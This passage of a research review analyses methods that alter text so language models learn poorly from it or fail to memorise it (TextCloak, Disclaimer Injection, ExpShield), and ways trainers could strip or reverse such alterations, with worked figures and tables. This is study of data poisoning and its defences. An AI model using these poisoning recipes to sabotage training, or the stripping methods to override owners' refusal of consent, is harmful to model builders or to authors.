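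The transplant is good evidence that these layers carry the damage. Whether they are safety layers is another matter, since copying the most altered layers would probably transfer the damage whatever their function. Some of the paper's other results also fit the safety explanation poorly:

- The damaged model does not refuse in the example they print. When they asked what country *Torpedo Bay* was filmed in, it replied with a description of a New Zealand drama film. That is wrong, but it isn't a safety response.
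- The method also worked on a Llama 3 8B that had not yet had any safety training. They trained it on protected TruthfulQA text and only afterwards aligned it, and its accuracy was 29.1%, against 56.5% with clean text. Zhang and Sun take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the warnings do harm even when there is little safety processing for them to trigger.

A more mundane explanation is that the model learns to answer questions that follow a warning, and then does badly when the test questions come without one. Putting a harmless sentence before each question would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and Sun report no such test. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test in their experiments on TextCloak, putting five random tokens before each science question and fine-tuning several models on the result. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 54.1%, a loss about as large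 as some of those from Disclaimer Injection, while Qwen3-8B lost only 0.6 points. A prefix evidently doesn't have to sound dangerous to seriously hurt some models' performance.

Zhang and Sun describe the protected text as readable, but they did not ask people to rate it. The question that follows the warning is intact, so readers can still answer it. But a website that warned of serious injury before every trivia question would be tiresome to use, and its readers might learn to ignore warnings that matter.

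### TextCloak: training a model to write damaging questions

RegText and Disclaimer Injection both follow a recipe devised in advance, whereas TextCloak searches for alterations that impair fine-tuning. For TextCloak, Zhao and colleagues train a rewriter, based on Llama 3 8B, that takes a batch of questions with their answers and returns reworded questions. They train it with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

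Its instructions ask for subtle cues and changes of framing that a model might latch onto instead of learning the task. They forbid it to change the answer, hint at it or alter the choices in a multiple-choice question. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The rewriter produces four different versions of the same batch.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of the surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, takes one step of fine-tuning on it.
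3. A program measures the surrogate's loss on a few clean questions that were not in the batch, usually eight.
4. The program scores each version and adjusts the rewriter so that versions with above-average scores become more likely.

The score adds up three rewards:

$$r=\underbrace{(L_{\text{protected}}-L_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{damage}}+\underbrace{\min(S_{\text{meaning}}-0.9,\,0)}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{\min(S_{\text{natural}}-0.9,\,0)}_{\text{naturalness}}$$

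The damage reward is the surrogate's loss on the clean questions after training on the rewritten batch, minus its loss on the same questions after training on the original batch. TextCloak thus rewards poor performance on clean questions, which is what the owner wants, rather than a small training loss.

The other two rewards, for meaning and naturalness, can only lower the score. To check meaning, a separate model turns the original and rewritten examples into lists of numbers and measures their similarity, where 1 means identical. A similarity below 0.9 lowers the score. Naturalness is based on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for more predictable text. The program divides the original's perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, by the rewritten text's and caps the result at 1, so the rewritten text loses points if it is much less predictable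 than the original but gains none for being more predictable.

Suppose the surrogate's loss on the clean questions is 1.0 after training on the original batch, and 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 after training on the four rewritten versions. The damage rewards are the increases in loss: 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. All four versions read naturally, but the fourth has a meaning score of only 0.6 and loses 0.3 for its change of meaning. The rewards are then 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 0.175. The program subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.083, to get 1.5, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.9. These values set how strongly training encourages or discourages each version. Training makes the fourth version less likely, even though it did the most damage, because it changed the meaning too much. Further limits keep each update small and stop the rewriter from drifting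 too far from the original model.

Training the rewriter took 1.5 to 20 hours on one powerful graphics processor, depending on the dataset. It could then protect a question in less than two seconds.

#### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, training on 1,200 examples or fewer from each. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Clean | Protected | Gain withheld |
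|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 | 411% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 22% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 | 72% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 | 43% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 118% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 | 705% |

The average loss is 17.7 points, but ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for most of it. On those two datasets, the model lost a large part of the ability it had before fine-tuning. On the other four, the loss averages 6.5 points, and on three of those the model still learned something from the protected text. The HumanEval loss of 7.3 points is hard to interpret because the test had only 32 problems, so the loss is a little over two problems.

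The protection fails most clearly on MATH, where a trainer who used the protected problems would still get nearly four-fifths of the improvement that the clean ones offer. One possible reason is that MATH's answers are open-ended. The rewriter is given the correct answer to each question. When there are only four choices, it could learn to vary its wording according to which one is correct, despite its instructions, creating a shortcut much like RegText's. That would be harder with answers as varied as those in MATH. But RACE also has four choices, and the model lost only 5.5 points there, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

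Zhao and colleagues also took the method apart to see which rewards mattered.

| Who rewrote the questions | ARC-Challenge | MATH | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (clean text) | 91.9 | 38.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewriter before any training | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Rewriter trained without the damage reward | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Rewriter trained with all three rewards | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 |

(The score of 42.7 on ARC-Challenge differs from the 37.7 above. Scores on that dataset varied a good deal from run to run.)

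They conclude that the damage reward is the key to the method. That is right for ARC-Challenge, but on MATH and MedQA around four-fifths of the loss occurred even when they trained the rewriter without that reward. The instructions already ask for misleading cues, so a rewriter that follows them well may not need the reward. If so, an owner could get part of the protection by giving a capable chat model the same instructions, without reinforcement learning, though nobody has tested this directly.

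The results for other models are uneven. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 48.6% to 23.1% on MMLU-Pro, close to its zero-shot score of 20.7%. Mistral 7B lost only 1.3 points on RACE. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, adding five random tokens to the end of each question did more damage than TextCloak: the model scored 51.2% with the random tokens and 59.7% with TextCloak. Random tokens also did more damage to Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 12.3% with them and 16.5% with TextCloak.

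Some of these figures are probably noise. Phi-4 scored 66.9% after fine-tuning on clean RACE questions, but 78.1% when RegText's words were inserted and 83.1% with word substitutions. The clean run probably went badly, since the alterations are unlikely to have made the questions more instructive. A bad clean run would also distort the estimate of how much TextCloak lowered Phi-4's score.

The damage also depends on how the trainer fine-tunes. TextCloak did the least damage when Zhao and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and the most when they trained only a short learned prompt. They also report that the damage largely survives paraphrasing the protected text or mixing it with clean text.

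#### Can people still use the text?

TextCloak's questions read far better than those of the other two methods. Three people and three language models rated 20 examples from each dataset from 1 to 3 for fluency and usefulness. TextCloak's questions averaged 2.94 for fluency and 2.91 for usefulness, compared with 2.93 and 2.99 for the original questions. The word substitutions of Li and colleagues scored 2.03 for fluency and 1.65 for usefulness. Half of the raters were models, so these averages only partly reflect what people thought.

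The ratings also don't capture some drawbacks of rewriting. In the paper's sample, the rewriter adds the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem. The answer stays the same, but the phrase gives students a hint that their teacher might not want them to have. The rewritten text is also more predictable than the original, with an average perplexity of 11.4 instead of 17.8. This hardly matters for exam questions, but an author who cares about style would be replacing her own sentences with blander ones.

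### Why RegText fails on exam questions

In the same tests on Qwen3-8B, RegText lowered the average score over the six datasets by only 1.8 points, from 69.4% to 67.6%. Fine-tuning on clean text had raised the average by 11.1 points, so RegText removed about 16% of the gain. On film reviews, models fine-tuned on RegText-protected text had often scored lower than they did before fine-tuning.

RegText needs labels that many examples share, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In MATH, nearly every problem has its own answer, so a word that predicts one answer doesn't help predict the others. Multiple-choice questions share the letters A to D, but the correct letter is unrelated to the question's topic, so RegText can't find words associated with "B" the way it finds the names of panned directors in negative reviews.

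If that is right, RegText's words should work no better than arbitrary ones here, and they didn't. Random tokens lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points when placed in front of each question and by 2.7 when placed at the end.

What the model has already learned must also play a part. In work on data other than text, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that pretrained models can use what they learned in pretraining to bypass planted shortcuts. But that can't be the main reason RegText failed, because it badly damaged the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B even though that model was already good at classifying film reviews.

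### What this leaves out

All three methods protect data made up of inputs and answers, but not ordinary prose, which has no separate answer for an added cue to interfere with. A warning at the top of a short story would be one more sentence for the model to learn from, and nothing in these experiments suggests it would stop the model from learning the rest.

Even in question-and-answer data, TextCloak changes only the questions. On a forum where experts answer medical questions, the answers are usually what a trainer wants. A trainer could discard the questions and train on the answers as plain prose, or write new questions to go with them. The tests on exam datasets provide little evidence about this, because most of their answers are a letter, a number or a short phrase that is useless without the question.

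Computer code is a different case, because the owner can check automatically whether an altered program still works. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FunPoison, a method for code datasets, and reports that altering 10% of a dataset is enough to damage models trained on it, while every altered program still compiles and does its job. Prose has no such test, so an owner has to ask a reader whether a rewritten paragraph still does its job.

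## Can one document be kept from being memorised?

Unlike RegText and TextCloak, ExpShield works on ordinary prose, partly because its goal is more modest. Liu and colleagues want a model trained on a news article or a patient's record to be no better at predicting that text than if it hadn't been trained on it. The owner adds words or characters that a browser doesn't display but a scraping program collects with the rest. Liu and colleagues intend the method for texts that exist in few other places, since it doesn't affect unprotected copies elsewhere on the web.

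### How much easier does training make a text to guess?

To separate memorisation from the low loss that any predictable text has, Liu and colleagues start from a measure called exposure, which other researchers had devised for random strings planted in training data. Take a set D of candidate texts that includes the text x, and rank them by the loss that model θ has on each, lowest first. The exposure of x is

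$$E_\theta(x)=\ln|D|-\ln \text{rank}_\theta(x)$$

Exposure ranges from zero, for the text with the highest loss, to ln|D|, for the text with the lowest. Someone who guesses texts in order of increasing loss will reach a highly exposed one early.

They then subtract the exposure that x would have had anyway. For this they use a second model, θ<sub>\x</sub>, trained in the same way on all the same data except x. The difference is what they call instance exploitation:

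$$Ex(x)=E_\theta(x)-E_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x)=\ln\frac{\text{rank}_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x)}{\text{rank}_\theta(x)}$$

Suppose a patient's record ranks 100th among 10,000 candidates under the model that wasn't trained on it. Its exposure is ln 10,000 − ln 100, or about 4.6. Under the model trained on it, the record ranks 10th and its exposure is about 6.9. Instance exploitation is the difference, ln 10, or about 2.3, and someone working down the list now needs a tenth as many guesses to reach the record. If the owner's protection keeps the record at 100th place or lower, exploitation is zero or negative, which Liu and colleagues count as a perfect defence.

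The loss in these formulas is always the loss on the original text, even though the trainer only ever had the protected version.

Training a separate model without each text would take far too much computation. The researchers instead train one model without any of the protected texts, and estimate ranks from a curve fitted to the losses of a sample. A trainer could guarantee a limit on exploitation by using differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can change the result much. ExpShield offers no such guarantee, but it is meant for owners who can't count on the trainer to use differential privacy.

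### Which words give a text away?

Suppose a record contains the sentence "She is allergic to mangosteen". A general model might give "to" a probability of 0.95 and "mangosteen" a probability of 0.001. If training on the record brings both probabilities close to 1, the loss falls by about 0.05 on "to" and 6.9 on "mangosteen". Nearly all the evidence that the model has seen this sentence therefore comes from "mangosteen".

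Liu and colleagues call such hard-to-predict words memorisation triggers, and propose that they are the main reason a model memorises a text. An owner can look for them with a small open model, because largely the same words were hard to predict for models from three different families. GPT-2, which the team used throughout, needs less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory.

To test the idea, they removed the hardest 40% of tokens from the training texts in one run and a random 40% in another. They then tried two membership inference tests. One uses the loss on the whole text, and the other, MinK, uses only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. The table gives the AUC for each. An AUC of 0.68 means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test correctly identifies the training text 68 times in 100.

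| Training text | AUC, whole-text loss | AUC, MinK |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Random 40% removed | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Hardest 40% removed | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The MinK column overstates the support for the hypothesis, because MinK examines mainly the hard tokens and so has little to find once those are missing from the training data. The whole-text loss is a fairer test. On that measure, removing random tokens lowered the AUC by 0.17 and removing hard tokens lowered it by 0.22, so the choice of tokens made a difference of only 0.05. Hard tokens seem to matter more than average ones, but these figures don't show that they account for most of the memorisation.

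### Hidden words and split words

The variants of ExpShield differ in what they add and where. In each, the budget b limits the number of additions as a fraction of the original text's length, so b = 0.4 allows up to 40 additions for every 100 original tokens.

The simplest variant scatters random words through the text and hides them with the page's styling, for example by giving them a font size of zero. A model trained on the result learns to predict each real word with noise around it, but the clean text used to test the model has no noise. The noise also takes up part of the training, since at b = 1 half the tokens in the average loss are noise. Random spacing worked better than even spacing, probably because a model can learn to ignore a regular pattern.

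Other variants put the hidden words directly before the triggers. These can be random words, words to which GPT-2 assigns an especially low probability at that point, or words chosen by a gradient search similar to the one Li and colleagues used for film reviews. Liu and colleagues tried both raising and lowering the loss in the search, and both helped, as they had with images. At a very small budget, random hidden words barely changed the AUC (0.888 to 0.881), while the best search setting lowered it to 0.782. This setting selected hidden words that made the next real word easier to predict. That gives the model another shortcut, because it can rely on the hidden word, which the clean text doesn't contain. But the search is slow, and in their tests on individual texts, Liu and colleagues ran it on only the 20 most exposed.

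The variant that works best in most tests puts an invisible character, such as a zero-width space, inside each trigger. A reader still sees "language", but GPT-2 receives four tokens ("lang", the invisible character, "u" and "age") instead of one. Training on that sentence teaches the model to produce these fragments rather than the ordinary token.

### How well does it work?

In a preprint, Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning several models on medical dialogues, Enron employees' emails, news articles and picture captions. They trained the models for long enough to overfit slightly, so that the unprotected texts would be easy to detect. By default, they protected 10% of the training texts.

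In two cases they also gave the attacker a privacy backdoor. The attacker trains the pretrained model on similar texts before supplying it, which makes the model memorise more during fine-tuning. The table shows the highest AUC from four membership inference tests on long passages.

| Model and data | Unprotected | Random hidden words, b = 0.4 | Hidden words before triggers, b = 0.4 | Split triggers, b = 0.4 | Split triggers, b = 1 |
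|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), medical | 0.888 | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| GPT-2, medical, with backdoor | 0.953 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.587 | 0.550 |
| OPT-125M, news, with backdoor | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| OPT-350M, Enron emails | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | 0.986 | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| BLIP-2 (3.8 billion), captions | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.509 | 0.551 | 0.519 |

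The paper's main result, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.55, is in the second row. The 0.55 is the lowest AUC in the table for a model trained on text alone, and it comes from the smallest model. On the Enron emails, the AUC was still 0.684 at the largest budget. With the tests set to flag 1% of unseen texts by mistake, they identified 98.3% of the unprotected Enron passages and 11.9% of the protected ones. That is a large reduction, but 11.9% is still well above the 1% that guessing would identify. For Llama 2 7B, the largest model tested but a small one by 2026 standards, the share identified fell from 72.6% to 5.5%.

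Results were better when the tests used each person's own text, which was usually shorter. Llama 2's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.545, and the AUC for the Enron emails fell from 0.987 to 0.640. These tests are closer to the situation of someone who wants to protect a few posts.

Putting hidden words before triggers instead of in random places made almost no difference to the language models, though it made a very large difference to the caption model. Splitting words helped the language models far more, and most of that improvement came without choosing which words to split. In the backdoored GPT-2 test, replacing randomly placed hidden words with random splits lowered the AUC from 0.766 to 0.648, and splitting the triggers instead lowered it further to 0.587.

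#### Individual texts

Every protected medical text in the backdoored GPT-2 test had an instance exploitation below 0.5 with split triggers at b = 0.4. Liu and colleagues describe the values for protected texts as close to zero, but a value of 0.5 would still mean a text had moved from 100th place to about 61st.

Among unprotected texts, those that were already easy to guess became the most exploited. The team explains this by saying that training concentrates on texts with a high loss, but that can't be right as it stands, because easily guessed texts have a low loss. The logarithmic scale used to measure exposure may be responsible. If losses follow a normal curve, a fall of half a standard deviation adds about 0.48 to the exposure of an average text, but about 1.30 to that of a text two standard deviations below the mean. The second text would look more exploited even though its loss fell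 by the same amount.

#### Getting the text out

They also measured how likely a model was to produce protected sequences of 10 or 20 tokens in up to 100,000 attempts. Splitting triggers lowered this likelihood in every configuration, especially for the shorter sequences.

It is less clear what happens if the model reproduces the text with the invisible characters still in it, since a person reading the output would see the original wording. Liu and colleagues say that companies should filter invisible characters out of prompts and answers, and that this helps ExpShield because nobody could then trigger the split pattern. But filtering the answers would also turn the split words back into normal ones. The paper doesn't report how often models produced the split version. The models certainly learned to predict it, since the training loss was 3.56 with unprotected text and 2.35 with split triggers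 at b = 1, although some of that fall is probably because the fragments are easy to predict.

### What happens to everyone else's text?

Huang and colleagues' image noise worked well only when they protected nearly every picture. ExpShield doesn't need other people to take part. When only 5% of the medical texts were protected, a membership inference test that compares the model with a reference model had an AUC of 0.552 on the protected texts. The AUC was 0.577 when the team left the same texts out of training, so the protected texts were about as hard to detect as absent ones.

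Wide adoption of the protection could harm people who don't use it. When 80% of the texts were protected, the remaining 20% became easier to guess than they would have been with no protection, because the model had quickly learned the pattern of the protected texts and the unprotected ones stood out. With 5% protected, the risk to the others fell slightly. Liu and colleagues expect the share to stay small because so much of the web is public, and they report no fairness problem when fewer than half the texts are protected. Expecting a small share is reasonable for individual authors, but less so within a specialised fine-tuning set, where one platform that protects all its users' posts could supply most of the text.

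### Can people still use the page?

Liu and colleagues report that putting an invisible character in every word doesn't affect browser search, text selection, highlighting or screen readers, and that translation still works for most words. Their demonstration page took about 2% longer to load. They rate words hidden with styling as less compatible with screen readers and practical only at budgets below about 0.1, whereas the hidden words in the results table used 0.4. Someone posting on a forum usually can't change the page's styling, but can paste in invisible characters.

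Other evidence on these claims is mixed. A Firefox bug report, martijn.martijn's *(zero width space) should be ignored while searching/finding text*, includes a complaint that a search for a setting's name on a documentation page found nothing because the name had an invisible character in the middle. Chrome found the name on the same page. Firefox has ignored such characters in searches since version 82, so the claim about search seems sound for these two browsers. The claim about screen readers is more doubtful. In a mailing-list message, Emacspeak's *Unicode zero width space*, a user of that speech interface describes hearing "zero width space" repeatedly on a web page. This is one user of one program, but a page with an invisible character in every word would be unbearable to listen to that way.

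Thai and Khmer use zero-width characters to mark where a line may break, so for these languages the team recommends hidden words instead.

Search engines are a bigger problem, because they would read different text from what visitors see. To avoid this, the team suggests marking protected pages "noindex", which asks search engines to leave them out of their results. A patient support group might accept that, but most journalists and bloggers need people to find their work.

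### What can a model still learn from the text?

ExpShield protects only the wording of a text. A model might still learn from a protected record that a named patient has epilepsy, and reproduce that fact in different words. Instance exploitation would not detect this, because it ranks only the exact text. The patient probably cares more about the fact than the wording, so the protection would do little to help them. A model might also learn a historian's argument, a recipe's quantities or a columnist's style from protected text.

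One of the paper's results suggests that the protection may reach further than that. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the clean medical dialogues lowered its perplexity on new ones from 65.4 to 38.3 (lower is better). Here is what happened with 80% of the training dialogues removed or protected:

| Training data | Perplexity on new dialogues |
|---|---|
| All dialogues clean | 38.3 |
| 80% removed | 46.9 |
| 80% with split triggers, b = 0.4 | 46.8 |
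| 80% with split triggers, b = 1 | 49.2 |

Training on the protected dialogues helped the model no more than leaving them out, and at the larger budget it slightly hurt performance. When all the dialogues were protected at b = 1, the model did worse than before fine-tuning. By this measure, ExpShield made the text close to unlearnable in the strict sense, although it was not designed to do so.

But perplexity is a poor guide to whether the model learned any medicine. A model trained on words split by invisible characters also predicts those characters in ordinary text. If it gives one a probability of 0.5 where the text has a normal word, that word's probability is at most 0.5, so the loss there is at least 0.69 however much medicine the model has learned. A better test would be to ask the model about facts that appear only in the protected dialogues, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

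An owner who wants to protect facts has to give the scraper something false. ShieldFont, a free web font described by TechSpot, puts different words in the page's code from those it shows on screen. It swaps about a quarter of the words for others of the same grammatical type. In its makers' tests, 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the original factual claim. Screen readers also work from the code, so they read the false words aloud unless the site uses a feature, still in beta, that gives them the real text. ExpShield leaves the real words in the code, where both screen readers and anyone training a model can find them.

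## Does the protection survive a trainer who tries to undo it?

Most of the results so far come from trainers who used the protected text as they found it. The designers of the text methods also tested some countermeasures, but not always the ones a trainer would think of first.

| Method | Countermeasures its designers tested | What else a trainer could try |
|---|---|---|
| RegText | Word-level augmentation (training on copies with some words changed) | Deleting words that appear under only one label |
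| Disclaimer Injection | Paraphrasing that keeps the meaning, other ways of fine-tuning, other models | Deleting the added sentence |
| TextCloak | Changing case, punctuation and spacing, paraphrasing, adversarial training, mixing with clean text, full fine-tuning | Dropping any source that lowers scores, training a model to reverse the rewriting |
| ExpShield | Perplexity filtering (removing text that a model finds improbable), continued training | Deleting invisible characters |

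In the test by Java and colleagues, word-level augmentation recovered 18.5 of the 29.4 points that RegText had taken off the score, or 63%. Augmentation is a general technique, and a trainer who suspected RegText could target it more precisely by running RegText's own formula on the collected text. A word that RegText has added to every negative review and no positive one should rank near the top, and the trainer could delete it. This search should take about as long as applying RegText, which took less than a minute. The trainer would also delete some genuine words, such as "Nolan", but these are misleading clues anyway.

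To test Disclaimer Injection, Zhang and Sun had a language model paraphrase every protected example once, with instructions to preserve its meaning and answer. The scores changed by less than 3%. But this was a weak test, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning of the whole input also preserves the warning. Zhang and Sun don't report trying to delete the warning, which looks easy to do. The method draws its warnings from a pool of 50, so in a set of 10,000 questions each would appear about 200 times, in front of unrelated questions. Ordinary software for removing repeated lines might delete them even if the trainer didn't know they were there. An owner could write a new warning for every question, but a trainer could then ask a language model to return only the question.

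### Diluting TextCloak

TextCloak went through more tests than the other methods. Zhao and colleagues put the protected questions into lower case, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and paraphrased them. They also tried adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps altering the inputs to raise the loss so that the model learns to rely less on small details. Adversarial training helped the trainer most and removing punctuation helped least, but they report that the damage largely survived every countermeasure.

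Most strikingly, their protection worked even when most of the training text was clean. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 20% of them protected and the rest from a similar clean dataset. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA, about as low as when all the examples were protected. When the other 80% were clean examples from the same dataset, accuracy was 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and 31.3% on MedQA. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' image noise left accuracy at about 87% even when 80% of the pictures were protected.

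So a small amount of TextCloak's output can spoil a much larger set of clean text. This makes it hard to dilute but also easy to notice. A score near 40% on ARC-Challenge is far below what Qwen3-8B achieves without any fine-tuning, so the trainer will know that something in the data is harmful. If the text came from ten sources, the trainer could fine-tune ten more times, leaving out a different source each time, and discard the one whose absence restores the score. This takes little compute with 1,000 examples. The trainer would then lose only the protected text, and an owner who only wanted to refuse consent would have succeeded.

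A trainer who wants that particular text has more reason to update all of the model's weights, and TextCloak did the least damage in that setting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger updates let the model adapt better to the protected text. Owners who test their protection only against adapter training may therefore overestimate it.

### What does it cost to strip a text?

Liu and colleagues argue that removing ExpShield's additions takes a lot of time because the time needed grows with the length of the text. But the time needed to split text into tokens also grows with its length, and every trainer has to do that anyway.

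Invisible characters have known codes, so a program can delete them in one pass, without running a language model, and recover exactly the text that the owner wrote. If the program read 100 megabytes a second on a single processor core, it would take about 19 hours to process 7 terabytes, the size of the training corpus that Morris and colleagues cite. With 64 cores, it would take less than 20 minutes.

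Thai and Khmer need these characters, so a trainer can limit the deletion to English text or to characters that fall inside a word.

Words hidden with a page's styling are harder to remove. The trainer needs a program that reads the style rules as well as the text to work out which words a browser would display. This takes more computing per page, and a trainer who collects billions of pages might not bother. But splitting words with invisible characters, the variant that usually protects best against language models, is also the easiest to undo.

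### One alteration against every later model

Even a method that resisted all these countermeasures would face a more general objection, which comes from work on face recognition. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering pictures cannot protect people in the long run. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person alters a picture once, before posting it. After someone has copied it, the person cannot change the alteration.
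2. The trainer decides afterwards how to train a model on the copy, and can decide again whenever a better method appears.
3. The picture stays useful. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30.
4. The protection tool is public, so the trainer can experiment with it. The trainer's model is usually private, so the person never finds out whether the alteration worked.

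The alteration must defeat every later model, whereas the trainer needs only one model that resists it. Releasing a better tool does not help people whose pictures have already been collected, because the trainer can ignore newer pictures and use the old ones. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the common view of the contest as an arms race, in which each side keeps responding to the other's last move.

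They tested the argument on Fawkes and on LowKey, a similar tool, using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity protected every picture that the trainer would collect. The trainer then tried to identify new, unaltered pictures by finding the most similar picture in the collection. The tools worked well against an ordinary recognition model, which misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

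The trainer then adapted by running the tools on pictures of half the celebrities and fine-tuning the recognition model on both the altered and the unaltered versions. The model's error rate for protected people fell to its rate for the average person. The trainer could also train a detector that found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. With such a detector, the trainer can discard altered pictures when unaltered ones of the same person exist, and can also see who has tried to hide.

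A trainer who knew nothing about the tools could succeed as well, by using a different model. The original Fawkes raised the error rate substantially for only one model, the one its designers had used to compute the changes. The updated version fooled its target model every time but failed against MagFace, a newer recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the fine-tuned CLIP. Updating Fawkes didn't protect earlier users either. When half of a person's pictures had the old alteration and half had the new one, the error rate on the new version's target model was only 6%.

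This is weaker evidence that the protection fades over time than the paper suggests, because the tools failed against models that already existed. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The failures are still bad news for the tools' users, but they show that alterations don't carry over well to unfamiliar models, not that they become less effective over time. Another experiment in the paper tests the effect of time more directly. Noise computed against leading image classifiers from 2015 worked on other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

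#### Does the argument apply to text?

Three of the premises apply easily to text: owners alter a text once, trainers can keep copies of it, and anyone can download the code for a published method such as TextCloak. Another premise, that the data stays worth training on, depends on the text. A textbook or a medical record may still be useful in ten years, while yesterday's share prices may not be. If a text loses its value within a year, an alteration that works for a year is good enough.

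Some evidence suggests that protection for text also weakens against newer models. The word substitutions that Li, Liu and Gao designed in 2023 worked on small models of the time. When Zhao and colleagues tried an adapted version on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average score over six datasets by 1.9 points, or about 17% of the gain from fine-tuning on clean text. But the tasks also changed, from classifying reviews and news to answering exam questions, so the newer model may not be the reason for the weaker effect.

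Old copies are another problem. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in their tests that a single unprotected picture greatly weakened the protection of all the others, and they note that a trainer could use pictures posted before the first protection tools appeared. A writer who starts protecting her essays now has the same problem with copies that others made years ago. She can still protect new work, where text has an advantage over faces because an old essay does not contain the argument of a new one in the way that an old photograph identifies the same face.

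Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible defence against an adaptive trainer, in which each person's alteration depends on a secret random choice. A trainer who learned to resist some people's alterations might then not resist someone else's. The researchers describe designing such a method as an open problem, and even with one, a trainer could still wait for a better model.

### Learning to reverse the protection

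Public tools create a further weakness, because a trainer can use them to produce examples of what protection does. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, turned this into a way of cleaning images:

1. The trainer finds a few unprotected pictures of the same kind. They may date from before the owner started using the tool, or a visitor may have photographed them in a gallery.
2. The trainer runs the public tool on these pictures, which gives pairs of unprotected and protected versions.
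3. On the pairs, the trainer trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works in many small steps, to turn a protected picture back into the original.
4. The model then cleans all the other protected pictures, whose originals the trainer has never seen.

The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On the clean pictures the accuracy was 94.0%.

| Protection | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
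|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 23.8 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Fowl and colleagues' noise | 9.5 | 81.8 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 13.7 | 9.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

The smaller set of pairs, only 1% of the size of the training set, restored almost all of the accuracy lost to Huang and colleagues' noise. The one-pixel shortcut, which makes large changes to very few pixels, resisted adversarial training completely, but BridgePure still overcame it. Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each figure, which slightly overstates how well the method works, though a trainer with some clean test pictures could choose a setting the same way. In a test on the faces of 100 people, 500 pairs raised accuracy from 1.7% to 87.8%, the same as with clean pictures.

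Wang and colleagues also tried BridgePure on paintings by one artist, with his consent. They protected 20 paintings with Glaze or with Mist, a similar tool, and then fine-tuned an image generator on them. Its pictures were covered in irregular patterns or blocks, which is the effect the tools are designed to have. After BridgePure had learned from only five or ten other paintings by the same artist, it cleaned the 20 protected ones, and the generator's pictures no longer had these flaws. This evidence is a set of sample pictures based on one artist's work, so it is weaker than the accuracy figures, but it fits earlier work. Wang and colleagues list five other techniques that undermine such tools, and cite a 2024 paper by Hönig and others whose title states that these alterations "Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI".

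A trainer could try the same thing with text. Zhao and colleagues considered a trainer who has clean copies of some protected questions, but this trainer only mixed them into the training data. A trainer could instead pair those copies with their protected versions and use the pairs to teach a language model to turn TextCloak's questions back into plain ones. The language model would only need to remove whatever misleads the trained model, not recover the exact wording. The image results don't prove that this would work, because TextCloak rewrites whole sentences while image noise leaves nearly all of the picture intact.

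Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services verify that users own the material they submit. This could make pairs harder to get from an online service, but not from a tool that people can run on their own computers.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The image methods in the previous table were tested on classifiers that started with random weights. Few people would now train a classifier that way, since a pretrained network needs much less data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues protected CIFAR-10 with several existing methods and compared a randomly initialized ResNet-18 with one pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network reached 84.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean images.

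| Protection | Accuracy, new network | Accuracy, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 16.4 | 61.8 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.3 | 23.2 |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues' own method) | 10.2 | 14.4 |

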